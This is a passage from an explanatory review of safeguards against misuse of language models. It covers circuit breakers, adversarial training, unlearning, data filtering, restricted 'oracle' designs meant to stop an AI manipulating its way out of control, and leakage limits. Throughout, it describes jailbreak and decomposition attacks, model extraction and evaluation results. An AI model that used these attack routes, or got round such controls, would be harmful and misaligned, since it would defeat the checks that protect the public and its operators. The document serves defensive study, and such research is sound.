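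Circuit breakers target the model's internal representation of harmful content. The developer runs harmful and harmless examples through the original model and records the activations. Training then adds small adjustments to the model with two goals:

- On harmless examples, the new activations should match the old ones.
- On harmful examples, the new activations should be at right angles to the old ones, so that the two have nothing in common in the mathematical sense.

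If each activation had only two numbers, (3, 4) might become (4, −3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, which means the old and new activations are at right angles. Later layers depend on the old pattern, so the model's processing of the harmful content should break down without it.

Circuit breakers were attractive because they do not require a list of attacks. The model presumably has to represent harmful content to write it, no matter how an attacker words the question. The defence therefore assumes that this representation is much the same for every wording, including wordings missing from the training examples.

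### What later tests found

The impressive early results have not lasted. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks against circuit breakers and reached a 100% success rate. In 2026 Hu and colleagues retested several training methods on Llama 3 8B with 100 harmful requests. The table gives the success rate in per cent for four kinds of attack, then the share of requests for which at least one attack in the study worked. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model answered.

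| Training method | Machine-made string | Rewording by another model | Random variations | Natural question written to fit the answer | Any attack | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
| Continuous adversarial | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| Latent adversarial | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67 |
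| Mixed word-level and continuous | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 46 |
| Distributional adversarial | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46 |

The first four methods all defend well against machine-made strings but poorly against natural questions. Hu and colleagues explain this by separating two errors. Training may fail to find the worst change to a given question, or the questions it starts from may not cover the ways people ask. Earlier work concentrated on the first error, so a model can resist a carefully optimised string but answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense.

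Their own method, in the last row, is meant to reduce both. It starts from a harmful answer and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write questions that would naturally lead to that answer. The researchers generated 1,000 questions for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best, and ran continuous adversarial training on those. Raising the number of questions per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of the natural-question attack from 54% to 22%. Training on the natural questions without the continuous attacks left the model open to random variations, which succeeded 88% of the time.

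The improvement is real but probably smaller than it looks. The new method resists one attack much better than its rivals do, but that attack uses the same technique as the method's training questions, though with harmful requests from a different collection. Adversarial training mainly strengthens a model against the types of attack it includes, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* points out, so a natural question from another source might succeed more often. Even on these tests, at least one attack worked for 36 of the 100 requests.

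The method also made false refusals more common. The original model answered 66% of the harmless questions in the last column, and most of the adversarially trained versions answered fewer than half. The model with circuit breakers answered 67%, but this is not a fair comparison because its training data included the same set of questions.

### Reasoning about a written policy

If refusal training fails because models learn superficial cues, teaching them the rules may help. OpenAI announced this approach in *Deliberative alignment* (2024) and used it for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The model learns the text of a safety policy and how to work out which parts apply to the question.

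Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, set out the usual procedure:

1. The developer collects harmful and harmless questions and labels each with a safety category.
2. A strong reasoning model receives each question together with the policy for its category, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. The developer deletes the policy from the examples and uses another model to weed out bad answers.
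4. The model in training learns to produce the reasoning and the answer from the question alone. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, often follows.

Deleting the policy forces the model to recall the rules itself, so the operator doesn't have to attach a long document to every question. *STAR-1* (2025), an open version of the method, has eight categories, each with a policy that states an objective and gives rules for responding.

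Reasoning should help a model handle unfamiliar wording, because a disguised request and a plain one should lead it to the same part of the policy. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* found that direct refusal training made models rely on superficial shortcuts, and that training them to reason from guidelines significantly improved their resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

Later tests show that models keep some of their old safe behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small models on the reasoning of larger ones and sampled eight answers to each harmful question. For many of the questions that a model failed on a single try, more than half of its eight answers were safe. An attacker who can ask again may still get an unsafe answer.

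The unsafe answers also seemed to reflect how the model behaved before the training, since the trained model's token probabilities were closer to the original model's on those answers than on safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to build a further defence, which generates eight answers and returns the one whose activations least resemble the original model's. It cut attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but scores on two tests of general ability fell by 8% and 11%. The largest model had 14 billion parameters and all the models learned from other models' reasoning, so a leading developer might well get better results.

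Reasoning does not guarantee a safe answer. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that appear cautious while they reason but then give an unsafe answer, particularly when a request is framed as educational or fictional.

### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Harmful behaviour keeps resurfacing after training. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem that is often taken to mean that training can never suppress such behaviour for good. They summarise the result as showing that if a model has any probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, and longer prompts do so more reliably.

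The proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text,

P = *α*P₋ + (1 − *α*)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and *α* is the weight of the bad source before anybody types anything. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The weight *α* is greater than zero.
- Whatever text comes first, the average score of P₋ is no higher than some negative number *γ*.
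- However much text P₋ has already produced, its next sentence still tells the two sources apart. On average, the logarithm of the sentence's probability under P₋ divided by its probability under P₊ is more than *β*.

For any *ε* above zero, there is then a prompt that brings the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

(1/*β*)(log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4).

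A language model continues the text it is given, so a prompt acts as evidence about which source is writing. Before the prompt, the odds in favour of the bad source, P₋, are *α* to 1 − *α*. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies those odds by roughly *e*^*β*, so after enough of them the bad source dominates.

If *α* is one in a billion, *β* is 5 and *ε* is 0.1, the formula gives 4.9, so five sentences are enough. If better training made *α* a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only one or two more. Other precautions don't help much. Picking the best of eight answers adds less than half a sentence in this example. A standing instruction from the operator forces the attacker to write more, but only in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker also has to outweigh those.

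Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained to behave well in chat. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and took prompts from it. The original model began behaving badly after about three sentences. They also found signs that safety training makes *α* smaller but *β* larger, and conjecture that it does, which would make bad behaviour rarer but let less text bring it out.

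#### How far the assumptions hold

The popular summary of the theorem is stronger than the theorem itself. If a model produces a harmful sentence 1% of the time, whatever text comes before, no prompt can push that probability above 1%. The theorem does not cover this model, because the probability of *n* harmful sentences in a row is 0.01^*n*, which soon falls below any fixed share *α* of the probability that a consistently bad source would give them. The proof therefore requires that harmful text make further harmful text more likely. Today's language models do tend to continue in the manner of what they have just read, and the Llama 2 experiment is consistent with this, but training might be able to weaken the tendency.

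The theorem concerns a model without filters, but an input filter should be able to spot the prompts in the proof fairly easily, because they consist of several openly harmful sentences in a row, typical of the bad source. This is only modestly reassuring, because practical attacks need not resemble the ones in the proof. Karne's indirect requests, for example, contained no openly harmful sentences.

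The most important limit for an oracle is how bad behaviour was scored. The theorem guarantees that the next sentence will be bad, and the experiments measured traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. Writing a rude sentence takes no special knowledge, but a correct account of how to make a weapon may take dozens of accurate steps. A prompt can make a model attempt such an account, but it can't supply knowledge the model never learned.

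### Unlearning

The remaining aim is therefore a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge after pretraining. A typical method trains the model to assign lower probability to the answers in a "forget" set of harmful questions while preserving its performance on a "retain" set of ordinary ones.

The results suggest that most unlearning methods hide the knowledge instead of erasing it. In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) compared the parameters that matter most for plain harmful questions, which unlearning had altered, with those that matter for successful jailbreaks. The two sets barely overlapped in the middle layers, so the jailbreaks reached the harmful answer through parameters that unlearning had left largely unchanged.

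Wang and colleagues then turned unlearning into a min-max problem. Their program maintains a changing set of jailbreaks, selects those that currently work, then finds and retrains the parameters they rely on. On a large mixed set of jailbreaks, this cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 4.4% for Llama 2 7B, but only from 16.4% to 12.2% for Llama 3 8B. Circuit breakers reduced it to 11.2% and 14.8% respectively. Wang's method may again be blocking only the attack routes it has seen.

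Fine-tuning tests more directly whether a model has lost knowledge, because a little further training should not bring back knowledge that is gone. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. An ordinary customer of an oracle cannot fine-tune it, but the test still shows that the knowledge remained in the model, where the right prompt could reach it.

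### Filtering the pretraining data

The alternative is never to teach the model the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

The researchers filtered the training documents in two stages. First, a language model extracted a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on sensitive biology. Documents containing at least two of these terms, about 8% to 9% of the total, then went through a small classifier to determine whether they dealt with the unwanted subject. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document containing at least two of the terms.

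The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that never showed the model the options side by side, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

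The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning much better than models with other safeguards. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the material that the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as earlier methods. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles was enough to make circuit breakers ineffective, but it did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the sensitive topics.

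#### When somebody supplies the missing facts

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when it appears in the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of sensitive papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. The same could happen if an oracle had a search tool that retrieved the missing paper.

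Filtering the training data protects best against attackers who don't know which facts they need. Anyone who can paste in the right paper has found it without the model's help, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use a search tool directly. But a novice may not understand the paper, and a model with good general knowledge of biology could explain it or combine it with others.

Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models largely closed this gap, because the models then failed the questions even when given the abstract. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied facts. A customer without access to the weights could not combine the two, but protection against supplied facts would still depend on circuit breakers, which adaptive attacks have defeated elsewhere.

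O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about the sensitive topics, on the theory that a wrong belief might be harder to correct than missing knowledge. This worked no better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the models learned enough of the subject's vocabulary, even from false documents, to guess well.

#### What filtering can and cannot remove

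Filtering seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering is better at removing knowledge than tendencies. A precise scientific fact appears in relatively few documents, so a developer can remove most of them. But a model needs no particular fact to insult people or go along with a harmful request, and it may have to see examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

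Keeping a model ignorant of dual-use subjects also makes it less useful for legitimate work. A model that has never read about dangerous viruses can't help a vaccine researcher, and nobody can restore the knowledge by adjusting a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues point out a partial remedy, which is possible because the model can still use facts it is given. An operator could keep the sensitive papers in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users.

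It is also unclear how well filtering works in the strongest models. The models in the study were far smaller than today's leading ones and had no training in conversation or extended reasoning. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology left in its training data, and multiple-choice tests of a small model cannot measure how often that would happen.

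## Limiting what a single answer can say

A model cannot reveal how to make a weapon if its answers are too short to contain the method. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, list two restrictions meant to stop an oracle from manipulating people: allowing it to answer only "yes" or "no", and resetting it after each question. Such restrictions can also stop a malicious user, but only if they limit what an answer can contain rather than just change the oracle's incentives.

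### The low-bandwidth oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed two designs under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets the highest possible reward if it escapes human control, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. If the oracle could choose any answer, it would give that one.

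The low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list *L* of answers that its operators believe are safe. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". For more varied answers, the operators can estimate the length *K* of the shortest dangerous message and allow every message shorter than that. Since nobody knows *K* exactly, a cautious operator would set the limit well below the estimate, which would also rule out many useful answers.

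The oracle's reward also has to end with each question. Suppose *L* is a list of companies, and the operators want to know which one's shares will do best over the next week. At the end of the week they rank the companies and pay the oracle

*R* = (|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r* is the rank of the one it named. With 26 companies, naming the best earns 1, naming the sixth earns 0.8 and naming the worst earns 0. Nothing that happens afterwards affects this reward. If later events did count, the oracle might gain by spreading a dangerous message over several harmless answers.

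People read these answers, so an answer can change the outcome it predicts. Investors might buy a company's shares because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle replies.

### The counterfactual oracle

Their other design rewards the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. On a small, random share of questions, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the event in question, compares it with the answer and pays the reward. On all other questions, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down before anybody sees what it wrote. The reward is

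*R* = *I_E* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I_E* is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't, *F* is the quantity to predict and *o* is the answer. The scoring rule *S* has to give its highest average score when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)². If *F* is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 scores −4 on average, while an answer of 8 scores −8. An answer that persuades a reader to release the oracle earns nothing, because the reward is always zero when there is a reader. This assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic process.

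Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. If a company was due to make 6 and the published prediction was 6, it made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw its predictions. The correct published prediction for this company would have been 10.5. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) later gave a formal construction of a system that plans in a deliberately altered model of the world and then acts on that plan in the real one.

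### Whether either design stops a malicious user

The counterfactual oracle design changes only the oracle's motive, so it does not stop people from using truthful answers to do harm. It also doesn't limit the length of answers, and Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that operators can ask such an oracle many questions at once.

The automatic process slightly narrows the range of questions the oracle will answer reliably, because the oracle has an incentive to be accurate only about things the process will measure. A question about a new toxin would get a reliable answer only if somebody was going to test that toxin. But legitimate laboratories measure toxicity all the time, so many dangerous questions would still get reliable answers.

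The low-bandwidth oracle limits the user as well as the machine. A system that can only choose among 32 short answers cannot give anyone a page of instructions in one reply. *K* is hard to set, because even a single bit can be dangerous to give to someone who already knows nearly everything else. A chemist who has worked out a whole procedure but is unsure of one step needs only a "yes" or a "no". Short answers therefore restrict a novice, who needs every step explained, much more than an expert.

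### The arithmetic of repeated questions

An answer chosen from a list of *m* possibilities carries at most log₂ *m* bits of information, which is one bit for a yes-or-no answer and five bits for a choice among 32 answers. Two choices among 32 can together distinguish 32 × 32 = 1,024 alternatives, and twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

A user who wants to know a temperature between 0 and 1,023 degrees can find it with ten yes-or-no questions, halving the range each time. A 3,000-character page of text, written in an alphabet of 32 symbols, would take 15,000 yes-or-no answers or 3,000 five-bit answers. That would be tedious for a person, but a simple program could do it.

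Answers that are each safe can be harmful in combination, so checking every answer on the list separately isn't enough. A single digit is harmless, but four digits in the right order can be the PIN for somebody's bank card. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about two oracles that each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer. Even if every answer in *L* is safe, some pairs may not be, and the two oracles might each deliver half of a dangerous message. They propose verifying and rewarding the first half before asking for the second. This removes the oracles' incentive to collude, but it doesn't stop a malicious user, who wants both halves to be correct and will combine them.

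The restriction is much stronger if the operator also writes the questions. Users who write their own questions can give the answers any meaning they like, so "yes" might mean that a share price will rise or that the next letter of a recipe is a vowel. If the system only picks which of 26 companies will do best, even a million answers will still be about companies. Businesses that use a language model to sort incoming emails into fixed categories have something close to this protection, as long as the sender of an email can't change the categories or see the result.

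Attackers have extracted a lot of information from answers that each reveal little. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes attacks that recover a model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens, from a service that does not reveal them. Each reply is one token from a fixed vocabulary, so it carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Under the service's rules, recovering one score to between 6 and 23 bits of precision takes at least 1.53 to 3.57 queries on average. The best attack needed only about one query more than the minimum.

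### Withholding token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These are useful to developers, but attackers can also use them to judge how close an attempt came to success. Two wordings may both lead to a refusal, but the probabilities may show that one came much closer to getting an answer.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how much seeing more than the answer helps attackers. They tried to jailbreak seven models, extract the operator's hidden instructions, and recover text that the models had supposedly unlearned. Attackers needed about a thousand queries to succeed when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full written reasoning. Attackers who tried rewordings without learning from the replies gained nothing from the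 extra information.

Hiding the probabilities and the reasoning therefore slows an attack but does not prevent it. The figures are rough, and elsewhere Kaneko and Baldwin put the effect of revealing both at about a factor of ten. Their jailbreak tests also counted an attack as successful if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the answer, which is far easier to achieve than getting usable weapon instructions.

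Attackers may also want to copy what the model can do, since a copy would run outside the operator's filters. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, studied a service that shows the scores of only the *K* most likely tokens. The attacker knows that no hidden token scores higher than *τ*, the lowest score shown. The hidden tokens can therefore hold any share of the total probability from zero up to

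*U_K* = (*V* − *K*)*e*^*τ* / (*Z* + (*V* − *K*)*e*^*τ*),

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary and *Z* is the sum of *e*^score over the tokens shown. Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens and the service shows two, for which *e*^score is 6 and 1. Each of the other eight can contribute at most 1, so together they hold somewhere between nothing and 8/15, or 53%, of the probability.

For a small mathematics model with 20 scores shown, this upper limit averaged 91%, so the attacker knew little about the full set of probabilities. When the service showed true probabilities instead of relative scores, the uncertainty fell to about 18%.

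But even if an operator hides every probability, an attacker can train on the text, which the operator has to show users. Nie and colleagues trained a copy from the same base model as the original and measured how much of the original's extra skill at mathematics it gained. Training on the 20 visible scores transferred 12% of the skill, training on all the scores transferred 56%, and training on the original's written solutions transferred 96%.

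### Giving less detail

General chat models need to give long answers, so their developers limit the detail in an answer rather than its length. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the question's apparent intent. When a question read like an engineering exercise, o3 gave full calculations for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, then refused a blunter request for the same information.

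With safe completions, the model can also give a partial answer. The test is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user seems to want instructions for wrongdoing. If a user asks how car thieves work, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods, but it should refuse even that if the user states a clear intention to do harm.

During training, each answer earns a reward of

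*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. Suppose a complete, dangerous answer has *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, a bare refusal has *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, and a safe overview has *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1. They earn 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. The formula does tolerate minor violations. A complete answer that breaks the policy only slightly, with *s* = 0.7, earns 0.7 and beats the overview.

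Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained on safe completions gave safer answers to dual-use questions and was about as safe on openly malicious ones. In a separate comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

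On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, and the new one scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts, 14.7% had the potential for moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the new training may explain only part of that improvement. The main test also used a sample of ordinary traffic, which is much easier to handle safely than questions from a determined attacker.

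An independent test gave less encouraging results. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of questions, each with a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, and put them to 20 models. For the dual-use questions, an automatic grader judged 52% of the direct answers unsafe, and 58% of the answers that stayed on the topic but stayed general. It judged only 19% unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely.

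High-level answers may do badly partly because models give them to the riskiest questions. Still, 58% is far too high for an operator to treat vagueness as a safeguard. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that an answer without steps can still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. This fits the finding that models stayed safe across all three versions of a task less often when the task was to explain something or help with a fault than when it was to write a plan.

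The amount of detail also depended on the wording. Uppaal and colleagues asked each dual-use question in five ways. On average, the models answered all five safely for only 53% of the questions, so an attacker who tried every wording would have got at least one unsafe answer for the other 47%. When asked directly afterwards, GPT-5.4 often recognised that a question it had answered unsafely called for a restricted answer or a refusal. In those cases it could detect the risk but had not kept the dangerous detail out of its answer.

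The grader is a weak point of this study. On dual-use questions, its harm scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the human graders differed from one another by 0.56.

### What a refusal reveals

A refusal contains no instructions, but it can reveal something about the subject of the question. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described a technique it calls guardrail-based vulnerability discovery. According to its *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, the safeguards that keep AI models from helping attackers can also help defenders find problems. If a safeguard triggers more often on flawed code, its response to a piece of code is evidence about whether that code is flawed.

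Suppose 10% of the programs a user submits have a serious flaw, and the safeguard refuses 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Of every 1,000 programs, it refuses 80 flawed ones and 45 others, so a refusal raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 64%. An ordinary answer lowers it to about 2%. These rates are invented, but the response reveals something about the program whenever the two refusal rates differ. A visible switch to a weaker model, which Claude Fable 5 makes instead of refusing, gives the same signal. Attackers can see this signal as easily as defenders can, and could use it to choose which programs to study.

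A refusal counts as one of the possible answers when an operator works out how much an oracle can reveal. An oracle that can say "yes", say "no" or decline has three possible answers, so each answer carries up to 1.58 bits. Twenty answers can distinguish about 3.5 billion alternatives, compared with about a million for "yes" and "no" alone.

Refusing every request to check code for flaws would remove the signal, but it would also turn away every programmer who wants to fix those flaws.

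## Harm assembled from many harmless answers

Limits on a single answer do little against an attacker who splits a harmful question into several that look harmless, asks them separately and combines the answers. Researchers call this decomposition. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, give the example of the person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. According to press reports, the bomber asked ChatGPT how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than how to build a bomb. A filter that blocked those questions would also block them when they came from hunters or people planning a party.

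### An attacker who needs no forbidden answer

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines two attackers by what each counts as success. A "security adversary", such as someone using a jailbreak, wants the model to produce a forbidden text and either gets it or doesn't. An "inferential adversary" wants to know something, and makes progress with every answer that raises their confidence in the right conclusion. A model could give an inferential adversary everything they need without ever producing a forbidden text.

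One test of this attack used 744 multiple-choice questions related to dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. At least one of two guard models had flagged each question, so asking it directly would have set off a filter. Small models acted as attackers. They could ask a much larger model behind several filters up to six questions, and then had to answer the original question. For comparison, the same small models also used PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works.

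The small models got more information from decomposition than from the jailbreak, and decomposition set off the filters less often. An earlier version of the paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), gives figures for a smaller set of 99 questions. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, the filters flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per decomposition attack on the biology questions, compared with 1.15 per jailbreak attack.

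The method also worked on a version of Llama 3.1 after unlearning had cut its score on the full test from 66% to 37.5%. Presumably the smaller questions drew on ordinary knowledge that the unlearning had not removed. But some questions could not be split. When the answer was a single number, no easier question led to it, and the small model asked the original question again.

Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark shows how decomposition compares with stronger jailbreaks. It contains 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that an attacker obtained:

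| Model | Direct question | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

Splitting questions into smaller ones made the most difference for GPT-5, the model that best resisted jailbreaks. It answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the smaller ones. These models are no longer current, and 50 questions is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because better refusals don't help when the attacker asks only questions the model hasn't learned to refuse.

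### Measuring what leaks

Glukhov and colleagues measure the harm by how much the attacker learns. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before asking anything, and *p*′ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

*p*′ × log(*p*′/*p*).

If the attacker's confidence in the right answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 2 with natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the formula multiplies by *p*′, the attacker's final confidence, which is still very low.

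In the smaller experiment, decomposition by Mistral 7B leaked an average of 0.95 on biology questions, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak. On chemistry questions, the averages were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A defence has to work without knowing what the attacker already believes or will ask. Glukhov and colleagues therefore define a (*k*, *ε*) information censorship mechanism, which is a rule for altering or withholding answers that satisfies

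max E[leakage from *k* answers] ≤ *ε*.

The maximum runs over every starting belief in a given collection and every choice of *k* questions. E is the average over the answers the system might return.

Checking every combination of *k* questions is infeasible, so they also prove that if each answer leaks at most *ε*, then *k* answers leak at most *kε* plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another. When that term is zero, six answers with a limit of 0.1 each can leak at most 0.6 in total. To keep the same total over 60 answers, an operator has to lower the limit to 0.01 each.

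### Answering at random

The 2024 version of the paper describes one mechanism that meets such a limit. It adapts randomised response, a technique for protecting people who answer surveys. The system returns the model's real answer with probability

*t* = min(*ε*/*L*, 1),

and otherwise returns an empty reply, which teaches the attacker nothing. *L* is the most that any single unguarded answer could leak on average.

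Suppose *L* is 2 and the operator sets *ε* at 0.1. The system then answers 5% of questions and leaves the rest blank, even for honest users. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the mechanism multiplies the expected usefulness of an answer by exactly *t*. The protection is still limited, because after 20 questions the guaranteed limit has risen to 2, as much as one unguarded answer could leak.

Nobody would pay for such an oracle, and its designers offer it as an illustration. An operator also couldn't calculate *L* for a real model, because that would require knowing how much every possible attacker would learn from every possible answer.

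A second theorem limits how much any mechanism that restricts leakage in this way can help honest users. Roughly, an honest user can learn a lot only if what they want to know is separate from what an attacker wants to know, or if the answers steer attackers towards harmless conclusions. In principle, a good mechanism could leave someone asking about medieval history almost unaffected, but a toxicologist would lose a great deal under any such mechanism because toxicology is dual-use.

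### Reconstructing a database from its statistics

Statisticians faced a similar problem long before chat models existed, because they publish totals while keeping individual records secret. Suppose four people take a medical test, and the clinic will say only how many people in any group of three tested positive. The four possible groups give counts of 2, 2, 1 and 1. No single count reveals anyone's result. But the counts add up to six and each person belongs to three groups, so two people must have tested positive. Anyone missing from a group with a count of 2 is therefore negative, and anyone missing from a group with a count of 1 is positive.

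The clinic might add a random error to each count. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors have to be to prevent reconstruction. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) describes their model, in which a database is a string of *n* bits, one for each record. The attacker asks how many records in a chosen group are 1, and each reply contains an error below some fixed limit. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) states their theorem that if the errors are smaller than the order of √*n*, about *n* log² *n* random questions are enough to reconstruct almost the whole database.

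For 10,000 people, √*n* is 100 and *n* log² *n* is about 850,000. Both figures are orders of magnitude, since the theorem leaves out constant factors. According to *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012), a related result needs only on the order of *n* log *n* questions, or about 92,000.

To stop this, an office must add more noise as it answers more questions, or limit the number of answers. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) calls the theorem the death knell for the methods that statistical agencies typically used. The theorem also helped draw attention to differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of noise so that no single person's record has much influence on what the office publishes. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) showed that the attack is practical by carrying it out on Diffix, a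 system for answering statistical questions about private data, and measured how the attack's accuracy varies with the noise, the size of the database and the number of questions.

### How far the comparison goes

Oracles share the central difficulty that individually safe answers can add up to a harmful one, so any real guarantee of safety has to cover the whole series of answers. Privacy research moved from removing obviously sensitive items to limiting total leakage, and Glukhov and colleagues hope that AI safety research will change in the same way.

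Adding a measured amount of error works poorly for chat models, though. A population count that is off by 50 is still useful, but a drug dose that is off by a factor of ten could kill a patient. Most answers from a chat model also aren't numbers, and nobody has a good way to add a measured amount of error to an explanation.

Facts about the world are also available elsewhere. A statistical office may be the only source of someone's census record, while the speed of a bullet is in many books. An operator who limits leakage therefore limits only its own contribution. An attacker can look up the easy parts and ask the oracle only for the parts that are hard to find. This weakens the case for blocking easily found facts, since refusing to give them makes the oracle less useful to honest users and barely slows an attacker.

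The comparison with database reconstruction overstates the danger in one respect. Random questions are enough to reconstruct a database, but an attacker who wants to build a weapon with a chat model's help has to know how to divide the project, or have a model that can do it. Even for databases, several different sets of records may fit the same published answers. A collection of harmless answers may likewise fit both a procedure that works and several that fail.

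### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Practical defences look for signs of a harmful project and make no guarantee about leakage. The simplest ones reread a conversation as it grows. *THRD* (2026) uses one component to judge the intent of the whole conversation and another to judge each answer after the system has sent it. The second judgement influences the next turn, so one partly harmful answer may get out first. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trains a separate moderator on conversations labelled by people to warn the main model of hidden intent. This reduced the success of multi-turn attacks by 51.2%.

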